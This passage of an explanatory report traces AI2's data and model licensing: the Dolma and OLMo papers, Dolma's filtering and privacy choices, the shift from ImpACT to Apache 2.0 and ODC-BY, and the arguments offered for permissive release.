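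The Justice Department filed as the OpenAI case was heading into summary judgment, where a judge can decide issues without a trial. The letter's main precedents, *HathiTrust* and *Google Books*, bind the New York court, so they will carry more weight there than in California or Delaware. But a win for OpenAI might not settle AI2's own problem. The department argued that training "does not reveal anything to the public at all", which would help defend the training of OLMo but not the publication of Dolma.

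## The Dolma and OLMo papers and the move to standard licenses

Dumas co-authored two 2024 research papers, one on Dolma and one on OLMo. In the same months, AI2 gave up the ImpACT approach for both. It released OLMo's code and weights under Apache 2.0 in February 2024 and moved Dolma to ODC-BY on April 15.

### Dumas's credits

The Dolma paper, *An Open Corpus of Three Trillion Tokens for Language Model Pretraining Research* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), lists what each of its 36 authors did. Seven worked on licensing and release policy. Dumas led most of that work with Atkinson and Nam, the other AI2 lawyers, and Dodge, the research scientist who had also worked on ImpACT. The four researched data licenses, determined the risk level of the pretraining data and defined the release policy. Lo and Soldaini gave feedback and handled the technical details, and Nathan Lambert worked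 on release strategy, mainly how AI2 communicated it to the public.

Dumas therefore shares responsibility for Dolma's medium-risk rating. She isn't credited with collecting or filtering text. Lo and Soldaini discussed the choice of sources with AI2's legal team, but the paper doesn't identify the lawyers involved or the advice they gave. Anyone at AI2 could follow most major decisions about Dolma in weekly meetings and messaging channels, but legal questions were one of the exceptions.

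The credits cover more than the first release of Dolma in August 2023, since Lambert didn't join AI2 until that October. He gives the date in *Farewell Ai2*, which he posted on Interconnects when he left in 2026.

Dumas is also an author of the OLMo paper, *Accelerating the Science of Language Models*, by Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024). The first version, from February, itemizes contributions and lists her under "license creation and risk assessment". The later version lists her as an author but doesn't itemize contributions. "License creation" most likely refers to the ImpACT licenses, which AI2 developed while building OLMo, since OLMo itself was released under Apache 2.0, a license that dates from 2004.

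The itemized credits are better evidence of what she contributed than her place in the author lists. Lambert writes that he "squeaked onto the papers" for the first OLMo by being helpful and doing some basic training work, so authorship could mean a fairly small contribution.

### Legal choices in building Dolma

Soldaini and colleagues consulted legal and ethics experts early in the project and adjusted decisions about the data case by case. An ethics committee with members from inside and outside AI2 also reviewed the plans. The team made the choices below together, and none can be traced to Dumas personally.

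The team avoided Books3, a collection of pirated books that other developers had used for training. Dolma's roughly 56,000 books come from Project Gutenberg and make up only 0.2% of the corpus. Avoiding Books3 looks like a sound decision in light of *Bartz*, where pirated books led Anthropic to settle. But it also made Dolma less like the commercial corpora it was meant to resemble, and the team acknowledged that some models train on material the team could not acquire or redistribute.

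To protect privacy, the team searched web pages for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. It replaced each one with a placeholder if a page had five or fewer, and deleted the page if it had more. The paper gives two different sets of figures for how much data this affected, both below 0.2% of the web data. The team also used a tool to scan the code for passwords and similar secrets, and removed any file with a match.

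In experiments with small models, masking or removing the personal details did not affect performance. But the search covered only information with a recognizable format. Software that can spot names or home addresses in ordinary sentences was too slow for a corpus of Dolma's size, so a great deal of personal information probably remains.

The team was less cautious about toxic language. A strict filter would have removed about 29% to 35% of the web text, and test models trained on the remaining text generally did better. The team chose a lenient filter that removed 5.5% to 7.3%, to keep enough text for its target of two to three trillion tokens.

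People can use an online form to ask AI2 to remove text by or about them from Dolma. Removal applies to AI2's own copy and future versions, but not to copies that others have already downloaded. People also have to know that their words are in the corpus before they can ask. As was normal for such datasets, AI2 did not inform the writers or ask for their consent.

Reddit posts are an example of the problem. Dolma has about 377 million Reddit documents, which the team got from Pushshift, an archive of the site. Pushshift later stopped distributing the archive because Reddit changed its terms. The team relied on the terms in force in March 2023, when it collected most of the data, and excluded posts that users had deleted by then. Someone who deleted a post later would have to use the form.

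Soldaini and colleagues considered approaches based on consent, such as licensing data from its owners or setting up a trust to manage it for them. They decided against these because no leading model had been trained that way. Dolma was meant to help researchers study existing models, and a corpus built only from volunteered text would have differed too much from those models' training data. This is a reasonable scientific argument, but it means an open project follows the same data practices as the closed ones it studies.

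The team applied the same reasoning to the decision to publish. It acknowledged that the web pages in its dataset included copyrighted work and said no tool could reliably find it all at this scale. It argued for release on the grounds that every source was already public and already in use for training, and it referred readers to AI2's 2023 position on fair use. In an early version of the paper, the team wrote, "we do not claim that our decisions are correct."

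### OLMo under Apache 2.0

AI2's first OLMo release included one model with about a billion parameters and four variants with about seven billion each. AI2 also released the training code and hundreds of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. It licensed the code and weights under Apache 2.0, although it had issued version 2.0 of the ImpACT licenses only weeks earlier.

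For about ten weeks, Dolma remained under the medium-risk license, so an outside lab that followed AI2's summary could not have released a model trained on it under plain Apache 2.0. AI2 could do so because its own license did not bind it.

Groeneveld and colleagues considered the risk of misuse low, partly because the first models had not been adapted as chatbots. But they were already preparing a chat version in February, and the later version of the paper covers its release. In that version's ethics statement, they defend the permissive license without repeating the argument about chatbots.

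Groeneveld and colleagues tested their models on ToxiGen, which measures how often a model produces toxic text about particular groups. The original seven-billion-parameter model scored 81.4% and the final chat version 1.7%. Adaptation made the model more useful to ordinary people, including those with bad intentions, but also much less toxic by default. AI2 also published the code and data for adapting the model, so users could make their own chatbot from the weights.

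The other argument was that several labs had released comparable models under very permissive licenses over the previous year, so a stricter license for OLMo "would not remove the overall risk in the field". Taken literally, that is true of any single license. What matters is whether a stricter one would have reduced the risk.

It probably would have made very little difference for the weights. Someone who wanted a model for a purpose that ImpACT forbade could have used Mistral 7B, released under Apache 2.0 in September 2023, and the alternatives have improved a lot since then. Lambert's Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models* (2026), gives a timeline of important open-weight models, from Meta's first LLaMA to recent releases from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, that doesn't include OLMo. In his farewell post, Lambert describes AI2's models as "far from the frontier in performance", even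 compared with others of similar size, so a person choosing a model to do harm would have little reason to pick OLMo.

Enforcement is also a problem, as AI2 had conceded in its letter to the Copyright Office. An unenforceable ban mostly affects organizations that read and obey licenses. These users are the least likely to cause trouble, although they include some of the companies and public agencies that ImpACT's rules on weapons and policing were aimed at.

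But every lab can make the same argument. Once AI2 had released OLMo under Apache 2.0, the next lab could cite it as another permissive model, and no lab ever has a reason to be the first to adopt stricter terms. The argument also leaves out a lab's responsibility for its own work. AI2 could have refused to let anyone use OLMo in weapons even if a weapons maker would have switched to another model. ImpACT made more sense as that kind of refusal than as a way to reduce total harm.

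Groeneveld and colleagues also expected openness to speed up research into the harms, because more people could study the models. They added that reusing OLMo would save other groups the energy needed to train a model from scratch. These benefits are easier to believe than the claim about overall risk, because they depend on materials that were released with OLMo but not with most rival models, such as training data and checkpoints.

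### Dolma's change to ODC-BY

The argument from comparable releases is weaker for Dolma. Soldaini and colleagues called it the largest curated open pretraining corpus to date, so by their own account it had no close substitute. AI2 did not rely on that argument when it changed the license in April 2024.

AI2 cited feedback from researchers who had been using the data in ways it had not expected. Some were trying to work out what closed models had been trained on. Others were training multilingual models or testing methods that need less computing power. AI2 had already used ODC-BY for several datasets, including peS2o, the collection of academic papers in Dolma.

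The medium-risk license had not forbidden any of these projects, but its conditions on sharing made their results harder to pass on. For example, someone studying the training data of a closed model might well want to publish the passages they had tested. ODC-BY allows this, and it also lets them choose a different license for work they produce from Dolma.

AI2 also released earlier users from the old terms. People who had downloaded Dolma under ImpACT did not need to download it again, and anyone who had put similar restrictions on a derivative could drop them. The change largely resolved the complaint about Wikipedia, since ODC-BY covers only the collection.

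AI2 did not explain why the risks behind the medium rating no longer warranted restrictions. It said it remained committed to responsible development and pointed to the filtering of personal information and hateful content. Those filters were already in place when it chose the stricter license, so they can't explain the change.

The loss was greatest for privacy. In the June 2024 version of the Dolma paper, Soldaini and colleagues state that the corpus is under ODC-BY, but their data sheet, a set of standard questions and answers about the dataset, still describes the old arrangement. In response to a question about how they reduced the potential for harm to individuals, they cite a license that restricts what users can do. In response to one about the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, they cite limits on access and a license against discriminatory uses. An earlier version of the paper has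 the same answers, so the team probably failed to update them. But the answers show that the team had counted the old license as a safeguard for the people in the data, and ODC-BY provides no such safeguard.

None of these documents records Dumas's own view of the change. The April announcement carries only the institute's name. She is a co-author of the OLMo paper, which makes a case for permissive licensing, but so are more than forty other people. Her known comments on licensing by risk date from the ImpACT launch.

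### AI2's terms since 2024

AI2 still has some rules about use. Its *Terms and Conditions of Use*, in force from September 25, 2024, require anyone who uses its websites and hosted AI services to follow its Responsible Use Guidelines. AI2 can suspend a user without notice for breaking the terms, which is far easier than finding and suing someone who has downloaded a model. The terms describe the AI services as research and educational tools and warn users to check what they produce.

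Restrictions are more practical here, but a person whom AI2 bans from its online chatbot can still download OLMo's weights and run them on another computer under the Apache license, which imposes no similar rules.

AI2 has kept releasing models in the OLMo family, now usually spelled Olmo. In *Olmo 3*, its announcement of November 20, 2025, AI2 promised "the entire model flow" along with the models, with outputs traceable to the training data. Olmo 3.1, an update, followed in December. The latest models are the five that AI2 announced in *Introducing Olmicro* on November 30, 2026. They have between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and AI2 published them with checkpoints, training code and evaluations for researchers with modest computing power. On the same day, AI2 announced a wider series of releases that includes research agents and multimodal AI.

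AI2 calls Olmicro "fully open", a phrase that describes how much of the work AI2 publishes. Lambert similarly uses "open source" for models whose weights are released with the training data and code, and counts OLMo among them. The Open Source Initiative's standard also covers what people may do with the material.

Some outsiders now treat this kind of openness as ethical in itself, whereas AI2 had tried to show responsibility with ImpACT by limiting what people could do. Nextcloud, a collaboration platform whose users include Germany's federal government, gave Olmo 3 its highest Ethical AI rating, according to AI2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud*.

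Dumas's last known paper credits at AI2 are on Dolma and OLMo. At least one AI2 release, Paloma, has kept its low-risk ImpACT license since she left. Groeneveld and colleagues used Paloma to measure how well OLMo predicts text from 585 domains. Researchers who want to repeat that test must agree to ImpACT terms, even though the model and its training data no longer require them.
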